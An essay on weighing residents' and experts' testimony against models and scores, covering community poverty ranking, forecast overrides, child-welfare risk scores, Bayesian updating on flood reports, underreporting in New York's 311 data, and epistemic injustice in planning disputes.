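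Neighbors nevertheless knew things that the score missed. Before the meetings, the researchers had asked households to rank a few of their neighbors from poorest to richest. Among households with the same score, those ten percentile places higher in actual spending were ranked 1.3 places higher by their neighbors, on average. Controlling for all the score's ingredients individually, rather than for the score itself, reduced this to 0.9 places. The effect is small but statistically clear in both versions. These regressions address the same question as the matched pairs.

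The neighbors may have had extra information, but their rankings were slightly less accurate, mainly, it seems, because they were ranking something other than spending. They placed households headed by widows about 10 percentile points lower than other households that spent the same. They treated large families and families connected to local leaders as better off than their spending per person suggested. The connected families could perhaps expect help in a bad year. Favoritism doesn't explain the result. Meetings restricted to local leaders made no more errors than open ones, and leaders' relatives were less likely to get the money under community ranking than under the score.

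Community ranking also agreed better than the score with how people rated their own welfare, with an average correlation of about 0.45 compared with 0.34. Neighborhoods that did their own ranking made 60 percent fewer complaints, and their heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, since people may like a list because they helped to write it. But the self-ratings suggest that villagers and officials meant different things by "poor", much as the drought model in Malawi used a different definition of "affected" from the national committee's.

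The hybrid made about as many errors as community ranking, and in the follow-up survey people were no more satisfied with it than with the score. The design may be to blame, because a clumsy way of combining two sources can waste information that only one of them contains. Officials used the villagers' ranking only to draw up a shortlist, one and a half times as long as the list of people to be paid, and then chose from it by score alone, so whatever the villagers knew about the differences between shortlisted households had no effect.

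### Too many broken legs

Sales forecasting is a good place to test Meehl's warning, because the outcome is known within weeks and nobody has to choose which cases to check. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug maker, a food maker, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Software forecast demand for each product, and managers could then change the number. They were supposed to do so when they knew of something exceptional, such as a promotion planned for the following month.

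*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper from the same study, reports that the three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. So many forecasts can hardly all have been exceptional. The size of a change was a fair guide to whether the manager had useful information. Upward changes smaller than the median went in the right direction 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while larger ones did so 74 percent of the time. For downward changes the figures were 63 and 79 percent.

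Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that managers who make a big change to a forecast usually have a good reason, because it takes nerve to risk a mistake that senior colleagues will notice. They suspect that forecasters made some small changes mainly to show they were still doing their job.

The direction of a change mattered even more. At the manufacturers, downward changes cut the average error from 46.9 to 26.6 percent of actual sales, but upward changes raised it from 29.1 to 39.6 percent. About a third of the upward changes should have been downward, and another third were too large. The median error fell slightly after upward changes, so a minority of very bad changes raised the average. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. A resident's hopes or fears could bias a report in the same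 way, without any intention to mislead.

The retailer's staff looked much worse. Their upward changes doubled the average error, from about 32 to 65 percent. But they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales, and they called both numbers "forecasts". The software was also a poor standard, since repeating the previous week's sales would have beaten both the software and the staff. Frequent overrides can mean that people are imagining exceptions or that the model is bad.

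Some people are much better than others at recognizing a real exception. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers found signs that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events.

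*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cautions that the study sampled only 62 judges. The successful group was about six people, too few to say with confidence what makes someone good at overriding. But the study does show that a group average can hide a few people who override well. If a city discarded residents' corrections to its flood map because they were useless on average, it could lose good ones from the few people who watch the river every day.

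### Noticing that a score is wrong

People can also help by catching mistakes in the data or the software. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study this under conditions that nobody could ethically have set up as an experiment. In August 2016 the county began showing its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The software sometimes read items in a family's records as zero, so some workers saw scores that were too low or too high.

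In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Cases with the highest predicted risk carried a label that required an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception. Workers sent an investigator in 66 percent of the labeled cases, but in only 57 percent of those where the label was wrong.

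Workers reacted more strongly to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60 percent of cases whose true score was higher and in around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators later accepted more than half of the investigated families in the first group for services, compared with 15 percent in the second. Workers mostly did not react to scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

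The study looked at what is now an early system, and it provides only limited evidence about added information. The workers heard the calls, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before there was a score. They probably caught many of the errors by reading data that the software had misread. That is a good reason to let staff see the underlying records, but it is weaker evidence that residents without such access would catch the same errors. The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate, so workers who agreed with it were not necessarily right about the child.

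A newer randomized trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), measured harm more directly. Across 4,681 cases, teams of child-protection workers in a US county could consult a similar score for a randomly chosen group of reported families but not for the rest. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower among children in the group with scores, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score let them spend less effort on looking up a family's history and more on what had changed.

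The random assignment shows what the score added to the workers' judgment. The workers' own contribution is harder to establish, because law and practice ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. One possible reason is that the score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the workers could also consider whether a visit would help. Their conclusion seems plausible, but it rests on more assumptions than the finding that injuries fell.

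Showing people a model's answer can also change what they report. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, perhaps because judges could point to the recommendation if the decision went badly. A field worker who has already seen the flood map may likewise hesitate to contradict it, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the map is right. Taking the worker's report before showing them the map is safer.

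### When to listen and when to trust the model

The case for listening is strongest when someone reports a specific fact they have seen, the model's input for it is missing or outdated, and the fact has a large, well-understood effect. A collapsed culvert meets all three conditions, as did the type of maize that Malawi's farmers had planted. The farmers' complaint about the heat was a weaker case because it was still uncertain how much the heat had reduced the harvest.

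Testimony can also add more where the data leave a lot unexplained. Indonesia's poverty formulas accounted for only about half of the variation in household spending, so neighbors could know much that the formulas missed. If a river gauge already predicts the water level at a bridge to within a few centimeters, a resident's estimate will rarely improve on it. But the same resident may be the only person who knows that the road beside the bridge has washed away.

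The model usually deserves more trust than a person who weighs the same facts differently. Suppose a resident says a street will flood because it is low and close to the river. The resident may be right, but if the model already includes elevation and distance from the river, treating the report as new evidence would count those facts twice. The model also deserves more trust when the report is a general impression that a number should be slightly higher, or when the same person claims an exception in nearly every case.

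When a report mixes an observation with a prediction, a planner can keep the observation and use a model to make the prediction. If a resident writes that the drain is full of gravel and so the whole district will flood, someone can enter the gravel into a drainage model, which could probably predict the flooding better than the resident.

None of this works if the comparison uses the wrong outcome. The Indonesian villagers' concern for widows looks like a mistake if it is judged only by spending, and so does the retailer's extra stock if it is judged by average sales. A planner who finds that testimony adds nothing should first check that the test measured what the system is supposed to achieve.

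## How much should a report change the system's estimate?

After a storm, a flood model gives a 5 percent chance that a certain street flooded. Then a resident calls the city to say it did. A system that ignores the call stays at 5 percent, and one that takes the resident's word for it goes to 100. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, usually gives an answer in between. The answer depends on how often people report floods that happened and how often they report floods that didn't.

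### Updating on one report

Suppose residents report 80 percent of real floods and also report floods on 4 percent of dry streets, perhaps because someone gives the wrong street name or mistakes a burst pipe for floodwater. If the model is well calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 streets that it gives a 5 percent chance of flooding will have flooded. Residents will report 40 of those, along with 38 of the 950 dry streets. So 40 of the 78 reports will be true, and a street with a report has about a 51 percent chance of having flooded.

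The same calculation is easier to extend when it is written in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule gives one equation for a flooded street and one for a dry street:

P(flood | report) = P(report | flood) × P(flood) / P(report)

P(dry | report) = P(report | dry) × P(dry) / P(report)

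Dividing the top equation by the bottom one cancels P(report) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | flood) / P(report | dry)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.80 / 0.04, or 20. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 20 gives 20 to 19, which is 51 percent again.

A report's weight depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If people in another neighborhood report just 8 percent of floods but falsely report flooding on only 0.4 percent of dry streets, a report from there deserves the same weight. A report that is equally common on wet and dry streets has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate, however sincere the caller is.

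The starting estimate matters as well. The same call would raise the estimate for a street from 1 percent to 17 percent, or from 30 percent to 90 percent. The city can therefore think a hilltop caller is probably mistaken and a riverside caller is probably right, even if it considers them equally honest and observant.

### When a second person reports the same thing

If another resident calls about the street and the two reports are independent, the city multiplies the odds by 20 again. The odds become 400 to 19, a probability of about 95 percent.

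Reports count as independent here if a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Two people who call because they saw the same floodwater still count as independent. Their reports are not independent if the same burst pipe misled both of them, or if one repeated the other's post without looking outside.

A report that merely copies an earlier one will arrive whether the street is wet or dry, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 51 percent. Usually the city can't tell whether a report is a copy. Suppose half the people on the street would repeat any flood report they saw online, while the other half report only what they have seen. After one report, another person's report would then follow 90 percent of the time if the street had flooded and 52 percent of the time if it had not. The ratio is only 1.7, so the estimate rises from 51 to 65 percent. Even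 if only one person in ten would copy, the estimate rises to 86 percent, rather than the 95 percent it would reach if nobody copied. Asking the second caller what they saw, and from where, may therefore help more than waiting for a third call.

### When the model itself may be wrong

So far the calculation has taken the model's 5 percent at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that is a mistake. They were writing about global catastrophes, where a scientific report might put the risk at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. With X for the event and A for a sound argument,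 the formula is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the model is valid for the street, and that without a valid model the city would put the chance of flooding at 50 percent. The estimate before anyone calls is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 14 percent. The resident's report raises it to about 77 percent, compared with 51 percent if the city trusted the model completely.

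The report should also lower the city's trust in the model, from 80 percent to about 43 percent. The probability of a flood report from this street is 7.8 percent if the model is valid (4 points from real floods and 3.8 from false reports) and 42 percent if it is invalid.

A report that contradicts the model is therefore evidence about the model's data as well as about the street. If the model is wrong about one street because somebody left a drain off the map, it is probably wrong about the neighboring street too. If the same fault would affect both streets, the neighboring street's estimated chance of flooding rises from 14 to 31 percent before anyone there has called. A system that corrected only the reported street would miss this increase. Similarly, the officials' refusal to sign in Malawi was a reason to suspect the model's assumptions as well as its estimate of how many people the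 drought had affected.

Allowing for a faulty model also lets the system revise its estimate when the model outputs 0 percent. If the system treats that output as certain, the prior odds of a flood are zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, even if a thousand callers report flooding.

The 80 percent should describe the model's validity for this place and purpose, which may be much lower than its overall record suggests. *A Deep U-Net Framework for Flood Hazard Mapping Using Hydraulic Simulations* (2026) describes a neural network that reproduced simulated flood depths with a typical error of about 4 centimeters in the area where it was trained, but did not work in two new areas. Average error over a whole map can also hide failure on the streets that matter, as it did for one version of a flood model in *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood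 Prediction* (2026), which found only 17 percent of the flooded points along streets.

### Where the reliability figures come from

A city can't calculate the 80 and 4 percent from a list of complaints. If it visits every street that residents report and finds that half of them flooded, it has learned how often reports are right in places like those. That share is a posterior probability, which already reflects how common floods were there, so using it to weigh a report from somewhere drier would give the report too much credit. To get the likelihood ratio, the city divides the odds that a report was right by the odds of flooding across all the streets it covers. If 51 percent of reports were right and 5 percent of streets flooded, the ratio is about 20.

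That calculation requires knowing how many streets flooded without anyone calling, so somebody has to inspect places that nobody complained about. New York already does this for some problems. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) matched 9.6 million complaints from 2021 to 2023 with about 1.04 million government inspections of streets, parks, rats, food sellers and consumer businesses. They removed inspections that complaints had probably triggered, because keeping them would have made problems look more common wherever people complain. Predictions based on both complaints and inspections correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection ratings as predictions from complaints alone. The inspections covered only five of the 139 types of complaint in the data, so for most types a city would still have to use a figure from something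 similar.

Sensors offer another check. NYU Tandon's *FloodNet NYC Reaches 400 Sensors, Providing Citywide View of Street-Level Flooding* reports that a network of street sensors in New York has recorded more than 2,400 floods since 2020. The city could compare these records with past calls from the same corners. However, New York City's *Local flood report for Howard Beach-Lindenwood* (2023) notes that the sensors don't detect flooding in basements or away from where they stand, so the city would have to be careful about counting a report as false because a nearby sensor stayed dry.

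A track record is useful when the same source reports often, as a road crew or a volunteer river watcher does. But three correct reports out of three don't show that a source is never wrong, so a sensible system would start from the average accuracy for that kind of report and move toward the source's own record as it grows.

Most callers have no track record, so the best evidence of their reliability is often how they know about the flood. Someone who waded across the street an hour ago could have the address wrong but is unlikely to be wrong about the water. If the caller heard about it from a neighbor, either of them could be mistaken. If the caller only infers a flood from the heavy rain, which the model already includes, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the report should barely change the estimate. A system can distinguish these cases with one question about how the caller knows.

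### Partly reliable witnesses

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a witness whose reliability is unknown. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out how it works and compare it with a rival. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable witness always tells the truth. An unreliable one is a randomizer, who gives a positive report with some fixed probability, called *a*, whatever the facts are. The listener doesn't know which kind of witness is speaking and starts with a probability *r* that the witness is reliable. The chance of a positive report is then:

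r + (1 − r) × a if the claim is true

(1 − r) × a if the claim is false

The example's rates of 80 and 4 percent correspond to *r* = 76 percent and *a* = one sixth. One report still moves the 5 percent estimate to 51 percent, but the listener also revises their trust in the witness. Because the claim was unlikely, that trust falls from 76 to 49 percent. If a second witness independently says the same thing, trust in the first rises to 91 percent. Madsen and other psychologists, who have compared this model with how people revise their trust, call this fall and rise U-shaped.

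The fall in trust is reasonable if the 5 percent prior is right. But if the model is wrong about the street, the system has lowered its trust in a resident who was right. Accounting for doubt about the model largely solves this. With a prior of 14 percent instead of 5, the same report lowers trust in the resident only from 76 to 73 percent, because it mainly reduces trust in the model instead. A system that keeps long-term scores for its informants should still base them on inspections, not on agreement with the model, because otherwise it could gradually lose trust in the people who notice the model's errors.

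Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* criticizes the idea that unreliable sources answer at random. This matters when the same person calls twice. If an unreliable witness answered at random each time, the second call would raise the chance of flooding from 51 to 86 percent. But someone who mistook a burst pipe for a flood would make the same mistake in both calls, so the second would add almost no evidence.

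The rival model, from the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for every degree of reliability, including a source who is usually wrong. Merdes and colleagues point out that under this model, if a listener expects a source to be right less than half the time, a report of flooding counts as evidence that the street is dry. At an expected reliability of 40 percent, a resident's call would lower the estimate from 5 percent to about 3.4 percent. Some sources do lie systematically, but a city would need very good evidence before treating a call as a reason to think the opposite. Merdes and colleagues ran simulations of both models and concluded that neither solves the basic problem of working out whom to trust using only testimony and one's own prior beliefs, so a city will eventually need to send someone to check.

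These models also apply to instruments. Haenni and Hartmann (2005) treat witnesses, experts, sensors and measuring instruments alike as partly reliable sources. A gauge that sticks has a false-report rate too, and a system that requires this rate for residents but not for its gauges treats the gauges as perfect.

### Feeding reports into flood models

A flood model often has to estimate a quantity, such as the depth of the water, rather than a yes or a no. Forecasters combine its output with new observations through data assimilation. Songchon, Wright and Beevers, in *The use of crowdsourced social media data to improve flood forecasting*, describe this as adding the latest observations while accounting for uncertainty in both the model and the observations. In the simplest version, the new estimate moves from the model's figure toward the observation by this fraction of the gap:

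model variance / (model variance + observation variance)

Variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose a model estimates the depth at a bridge at 1 meter, with a typical error of 20 centimeters, and a resident says 1.6 meters, with a typical error of 40 centimeters. The fraction is one fifth, so the estimate moves to 1.12 meters. A gauge reading of 1.6 meters with a typical error of 5 centimeters would move it to about 1.56. Sixteen residents whose separate estimates averaged 1.6 meters would move it to 1.48, because independent errors partly cancel out. If all sixteen had judged the depth against a wall that they wrongly thought was a meter high, their shared error would not cancel, and the system would be far too confident in the result.

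In *Can assimilation of crowdsourced data in hydrological modelling improve flood prediction?*, Mazzoleni, Verlaan and colleagues (2017) tested two hydrological models in four case studies. They found that the accuracy of observations affected the results much more than how regularly they arrived. Even inaccurate, irregular observations could improve flood forecasts when added to those from a few accurate gauges. This suggests that a city would do better to paint depth marks on a bridge than to remind volunteers to report every hour. However, the researchers generated the citizens' observations artificially, so the study doesn't show how large residents' errors are.

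Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026) ran a test with real reports in *CrisiSense-RAG*. They had language models estimate what share of each of 110 ZIP codes in the Houston area flooded during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The system gave the models tweets, calls to the city's 311 service line, rainfall readings, aerial photographs and records of past losses. Measured against a federal map of the flood, the average error ranged from 8.9 to 19.6 percentage points, depending on the language model. Removing the tweets raised every model's error, by between 4.4 and 7.5 points. The most accurate model's error rose from 8.9 to 14.7.

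The tweets were so valuable because of their timing. People posted them while the water was high, but the aerial photographs were taken on August 31, after most of it had drained. A street that flooded on August 27 was nearly as likely to look dry in those photographs as one that never flooded, so a photograph of a dry street has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The system therefore didn't let a dry photograph cancel earlier reports of flooding. When both sources showed flooding, it always gave the text more weight. That makes sense for late photographs, but it would be a mistake if the photographs had been taken at the peak of the flood.

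The reports also led the models to errors that a likelihood ratio for a single street doesn't capture. In one ZIP code, tweets about a road that had become a river and a bayou far over its banks led to an estimate of 70 percent under water, when the true figure was 38 percent. The tweets could all have been accurate, but the estimate wrongly extended them to the whole area. In another ZIP code, where many reports described closed highways, the estimate was 35 percent and the true figure was 72 percent. Places with no local reports got estimates near zero even when they had flooded.

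### What silence means

The absence of a report is also evidence, and it is stronger where people are more likely to report a flood. In the example, no report arrives from 20 percent of flooded streets and 96 percent of dry ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. If no one reports a flood during the period the 80 percent refers to, whether an hour or a day, the estimate falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Where people rarely report floods, the lack of a report should hardly lower the estimate.

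Underreporting is hard to measure because an unreported flood leaves no trace in the records. Researchers now study the problem mainly through New York's 311 line, which takes more than three million non-emergency requests a year. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used the fact that floods cluster. If residents of every surrounding neighborhood report flooding, a neighborhood with no reports probably flooded too. Their model estimates flooding and reporting rates together, and lets the reporting rates vary with population size, income, race, age, education and home ownership. The estimated chance that a flood gets reported ranged from about 10 percent to 90 percent across the city's census tracts, which have around 4,000 residents each.

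Agostini and colleagues assume that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen. If so, the absence of a report would lower a 5 percent estimate to 0.5 percent in a tract where residents report 90 percent of floods, but only to 4.5 percent in a tract where they report 10 percent. A system that lowered both estimates by the same amount would send its crews to the people who call most.

The evidence for these rates is indirect. After Hurricane Ida in 2021, the researchers used reports from roughly the first four hours to predict which other tracts would report flooding later that week. Their model ranked a tract that later reported above one that didn't 68 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a simple count of reporting neighbors. A version with a single reporting rate for the whole city did equally well. Letting the rate vary mainly changed where inspectors would go, bringing the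 allocation closer to the makeup of the population. The researchers also checked the predictions against later reports, which come disproportionately from people who report a lot.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to estimate reporting rates without knowing what really happened. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that there is a problem, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how fast people report it. If 100 such problems each stay open for ten days after the first report and attract 200 more reports in total, the rate is 0.2 reports a day per problem, so the average wait for a first report should be about five days. In New York, the estimated wait for a typical hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. By the same reasoning, about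 40 percent of such hazards in Manhattan would still be unreported after two days, compared with 63 percent in Queens.

The duplicates have to be independent, so Liu and colleagues removed repeat calls by the same person. They warn that the method doesn't easily extend to private problems such as bedbugs, where the people who might report are likely to talk to one another.

Cameras can reveal floods that nobody reported. In *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to look for floodwater in 926,212 dashcam images from a storm in New York in September 2023. They found that 113,738 people lived in areas with a high risk of flooding that 311 reports, street sensors and the city's stormwater maps had all missed.

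Modeling floods separately from reports of floods can make predictions much better. Qin, Jia and Farzan (2026), in *A Latent Model of Street-Level Urban Flood Prediction Using Open Data*, trained two models on residents' reports from New York and tested them on floods that sensors had detected. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the model that learned only to predict reports scored 0.61, while the one that represented flooding and reporting as separate steps scored 0.85. A model trained on the sensor data scored 0.93, so reports did not fully replace measurement.

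Researchers disagree about who under-reports. Agostini and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Balachandar and colleagues all found higher reporting rates where more residents are white. Qin and colleagues found the opposite, which they suggest may be due to differences in request types and methods. A city should therefore be wary of borrowing a demographic correction from another study, since it could push the estimates in the wrong direction. But making no correction can also bias the results. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which describes an AI system for sorting New York's complaints, acknowledges that its fairness measure carries over differences in reporting rates unless they are corrected beforehand.

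### Are the numbers just guesses?

One objection to this approach is that nobody knows the numbers. The 80 percent, the 4 percent and the chance that the model is valid were invented for the example, and many real systems would have little better to go on. A figure like 77 percent could make a guess look like a measurement.

The objection is right about the precision, but a system that leaves the numbers out is still guessing. Ignoring residents amounts to using a likelihood ratio of 1, and always believing them amounts to using an infinite one. Both are worse guesses than 20 for most reports of a flooded street. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate estimates of a model's chance of being wrong will rarely be available, but argue that even crude ones can change how a risk is assessed.

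It is better to vary the guesses and see how the results change. The table shows the results after a single report, with one input changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance the street flooded | Trust in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 43% |
| People report 60% of floods, not 80% | 71% | 46% |
| False reports on 1% of dry streets, not 4% | 93% | 33% |
| False reports on 16% of dry streets | 45% | 62% |
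| Model 95% likely to be valid, not 80% | 61% | 78% |
| Model 60% likely to be valid | 86% | 22% |
| Chance of flooding 20% if the model is invalid, not 50% | 63% | 62% |

The rate of false reports affects the estimate most, so it is the figure to measure first. Whether people report 60 or 80 percent of floods hardly matters once a report has arrived, although it would matter a great deal for interpreting a lack of reports.

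Changing several inputs together widens the range. The least favorable values in the table give a 19 percent chance of flooding, and the most favorable give 96 percent. That range is too wide to justify calling the street flooded, but it may be narrow enough for a decision. If a city sends someone to look whenever the chance is above 10 percent and closes roads only when it is above 97 percent, it would send someone and leave this road open at every value in the range. The right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a threshold falls inside the range, the system should report that there is too little information to decide, instead of reporting the number in the middle.

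## When is it unjust to discount what a resident says?

If a city gives a flood report too little weight, it will make worse decisions about where to send its crews. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) argued that it may also wrong the person who made the report. She called this epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. Some reports deserve little weight, so discounting one isn't always unjust. But it can be hard to tell which reports those are, especially when software weighs them.

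### Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Suppose two people report blocked culverts, one from a street of large houses and one from a trailer park. An official sends a crew to the street but ignores the park because they think people there complain about everything. If reports from the park are just as accurate, the official has given the caller there too little credibility. Fricker defines a prejudice as a judgment that resists counterevidence because of some emotional investment, so an official who would change their mind on seeing inspection records that confirm the park's reports is probably mistaken rather than prejudiced.

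*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as an example. After the city switched its supply to the polluted Flint River, residents reported discolored tap water that smelled of sewage, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead. The residents were right, so they were given too little credibility, but the cause is harder to establish. Officials may have been prejudiced against the residents. They may also have feared blame, which can lead an official to dismiss an accurate report from anyone. The paper also describes political maneuvers that hid an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease to protect reputations. Officials could have had both motives.

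Hermeneutical injustice concerns gaps in a society's shared concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of post-partum depression before doctors recognized it as a serious condition. Husbands, friends and doctors treated women who had it with suspicion, because they had no concept that made sense of what the women described. A hypothetical planning example is a neighborhood beside a truck depot, a rail yard and a waste plant, where each site keeps within its legal noise limit but the combined noise makes it impossible to sleep. If planners have no concept of a combined burden, residents can complain about each site and be told, correctly, that it is within its limit.

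A gap in the available concepts is unjust only if it exists because people like the residents had little part in shaping those concepts. For example, flood victims in earlier centuries suffered no injustice merely because nobody yet understood groundwater.

### Quieting and smothering

Kristie Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, describes how hearers' ignorance can silence people. Testimonial quieting, as Dotson defines it, happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower" (quoted by an interviewer for The Feminist Wire). For example, a consultant investigating damp in an apartment block might interview the owner, the caretaker and a surveyor but never think to ask the tenants. The consultant would then have quieted the tenants without disbelieving anything they said.

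In testimonial smothering, speakers leave out whatever they think their audience can't understand properly. A tenant who expects an inspector to blame mold on bad housekeeping may report the leaking pipe and leave out the mold. A planning system will rarely detect the omission, because the report is accurate and looks ordinary. Corrections for under-reporting estimate how many reports are missing, but they can't restore what people left out of the reports they made.

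People also leave things out because they don't think of them as knowledge. According to a press release on AlphaGalileo, a study in Northern Norway, based on 75 interviews, found that local people underestimated their knowledge of local conditions, even though it was directly relevant to municipal planning. Mohsin Yousufi, who studies civic technology at Georgia Tech, noticed something similar in a flood-mapping project. "People would dismiss their own knowledge," Yousufi says in Tech Square ATL's *When Systems Don't Listen, Data Speaks*. This resembles smothering but is probably easier to remedy, because someone who thinks that only measurements count may just need to be asked where the water came up last time, whereas someone who expects a hostile reception needs a different listener.

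### Three planning disputes

In Barry, a coastal town in South Wales, residents have opposed a plant for burning waste wood since a developer proposed it in 2008. The site is in the docks, 100 meters from new waterfront housing and 400 meters from a deprived ward. Hacking, Evans and Lewis, who wrote *Expertise, trading zones and the planning system* (2024), helped the campaigners measure air quality and interviewed 18 people about the dispute.

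Residents objected to the developer's model of the smoke plume, saying that the surrounding hills steer the wind and that warm air sometimes settles over cooler air (a temperature inversion) and traps smoke beneath it. One resident wanted the regulator to know that "This isn't in your models" and complained that it wasn't listening. Hacking and colleagues see a testimonial injustice in disputes like this one, where officials often dismiss residents' accounts as anecdotal but treat the developer's consultants as objective.

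The objection is useful testimony because it names something that may be missing from a model, as Malawi's farmers did when they blamed the heat. But the study didn't test whether inversions trap smoke over Barry often enough to matter, so it can't show how much credibility the residents deserved on this point. Its evidence also came mostly from one side, since 16 of the 18 interviewees were community members and the developer declined to take part. One resident said that the regulators had become more respectful as the community's knowledge grew. In September 2023, the plant had not opened and the planning decision was still pending after 15 years of campaigning.

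When tenants in New York report having no heat, their testimony alone is rarely enough, according to Tech Square ATL. One participant told Yousufi's research team, "It's your word against the landlord's word." A startup called Heat Seek therefore supplies tenants with temperature sensors. Yousufi calls these "credibility boosters" because they turn the experience of being cold into evidence that officials accept.

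Preferring the sensor can be fair, because a tenant who wants the heat back has a reason to exaggerate the cold. Demanding proof from tenants while accepting a landlord's unsupported denial would be harder to defend, because the landlord has a stake in the answer too. *Epistemic Injustice in Technology and Policy Design* (2023) uses New York's heat complaints to illustrate how technology and policies meant to address epistemic injustice can fail, or even make matters worse for some groups. Sensors could harm tenants who don't have one if inspectors come to expect sensor readings from everybody.

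Lennon and Kamjou (2025) argue in *Epistemic injustice in planning* that epistemic injustice comes in degrees. They use the case of a conflict in an Iranian informal settlement, a neighborhood people built without official permission. In their framework, how much harm is done depends on which conditions a case meets, and meeting some of them can also help prejudice persist in institutions. Kamjou, Scott and Lennon (2024) used 39 interviews to study plans for green space in one such settlement, Farahzad, in the Tehran area. They found negative presumptions about the residents and disagreement over whether residents damaged the green areas or looked after them.

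Old aerial photographs could help settle the disagreement about the green areas, but not whether people have a claim to homes they built themselves, an issue that Kamjou and colleagues say was neglected. Lack of legal title may affect who can stay, but not whether someone knows where the stream floods. *Green infrastructure and informal settlements* (Kamjou, 2023), a thesis on two settlements in the same area, describes them as invisible in planning policy. That comes close to quieting a whole neighborhood, since planners are unlikely to consult people whose homes don't appear in the plan.

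### How software without prejudice can be unjust

Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice doesn't directly fit software, which has no emotional investment in a stereotype. McWilliams adds in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker considers every instance culpable, both ethically and as a failure of judgment, and it would be odd to blame a flood model. Other philosophers, such as Elizabeth Anderson, argue that institutions can be unjust in this way without a prejudiced hearer. Even on Fricker's account, software can pass on the prejudice of the people who supplied its data, designed its forms or chose its rules of evidence.

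A model can learn to discount residents' reports unjustly from ordinary office records. Suppose residents of a city's north and south districts each report 100 blocked drains, and 80 reports from each district are accurate. Inspectors visit every site in the north. In the south they visit only 50, find 40 blocked drains, and close the other 50 reports as "unfounded" without looking. The records show 80 accurate reports from the north and 40 from the south. A model trained on them will rate residents of the south as half as reliable as those of the north, even after the inspectors responsible have retired.

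Kay and colleagues describe a similar process in generative AI. Models trained on text from the web inherit its prejudices and mostly reproduce the voices already common online. Experiments would have to show how current models rank a resident against an official source. Kay and colleagues point out that the harm also depends on people giving the software too much credibility. A biased score does less damage if staff treat it as one opinion among several rather than as a fact.

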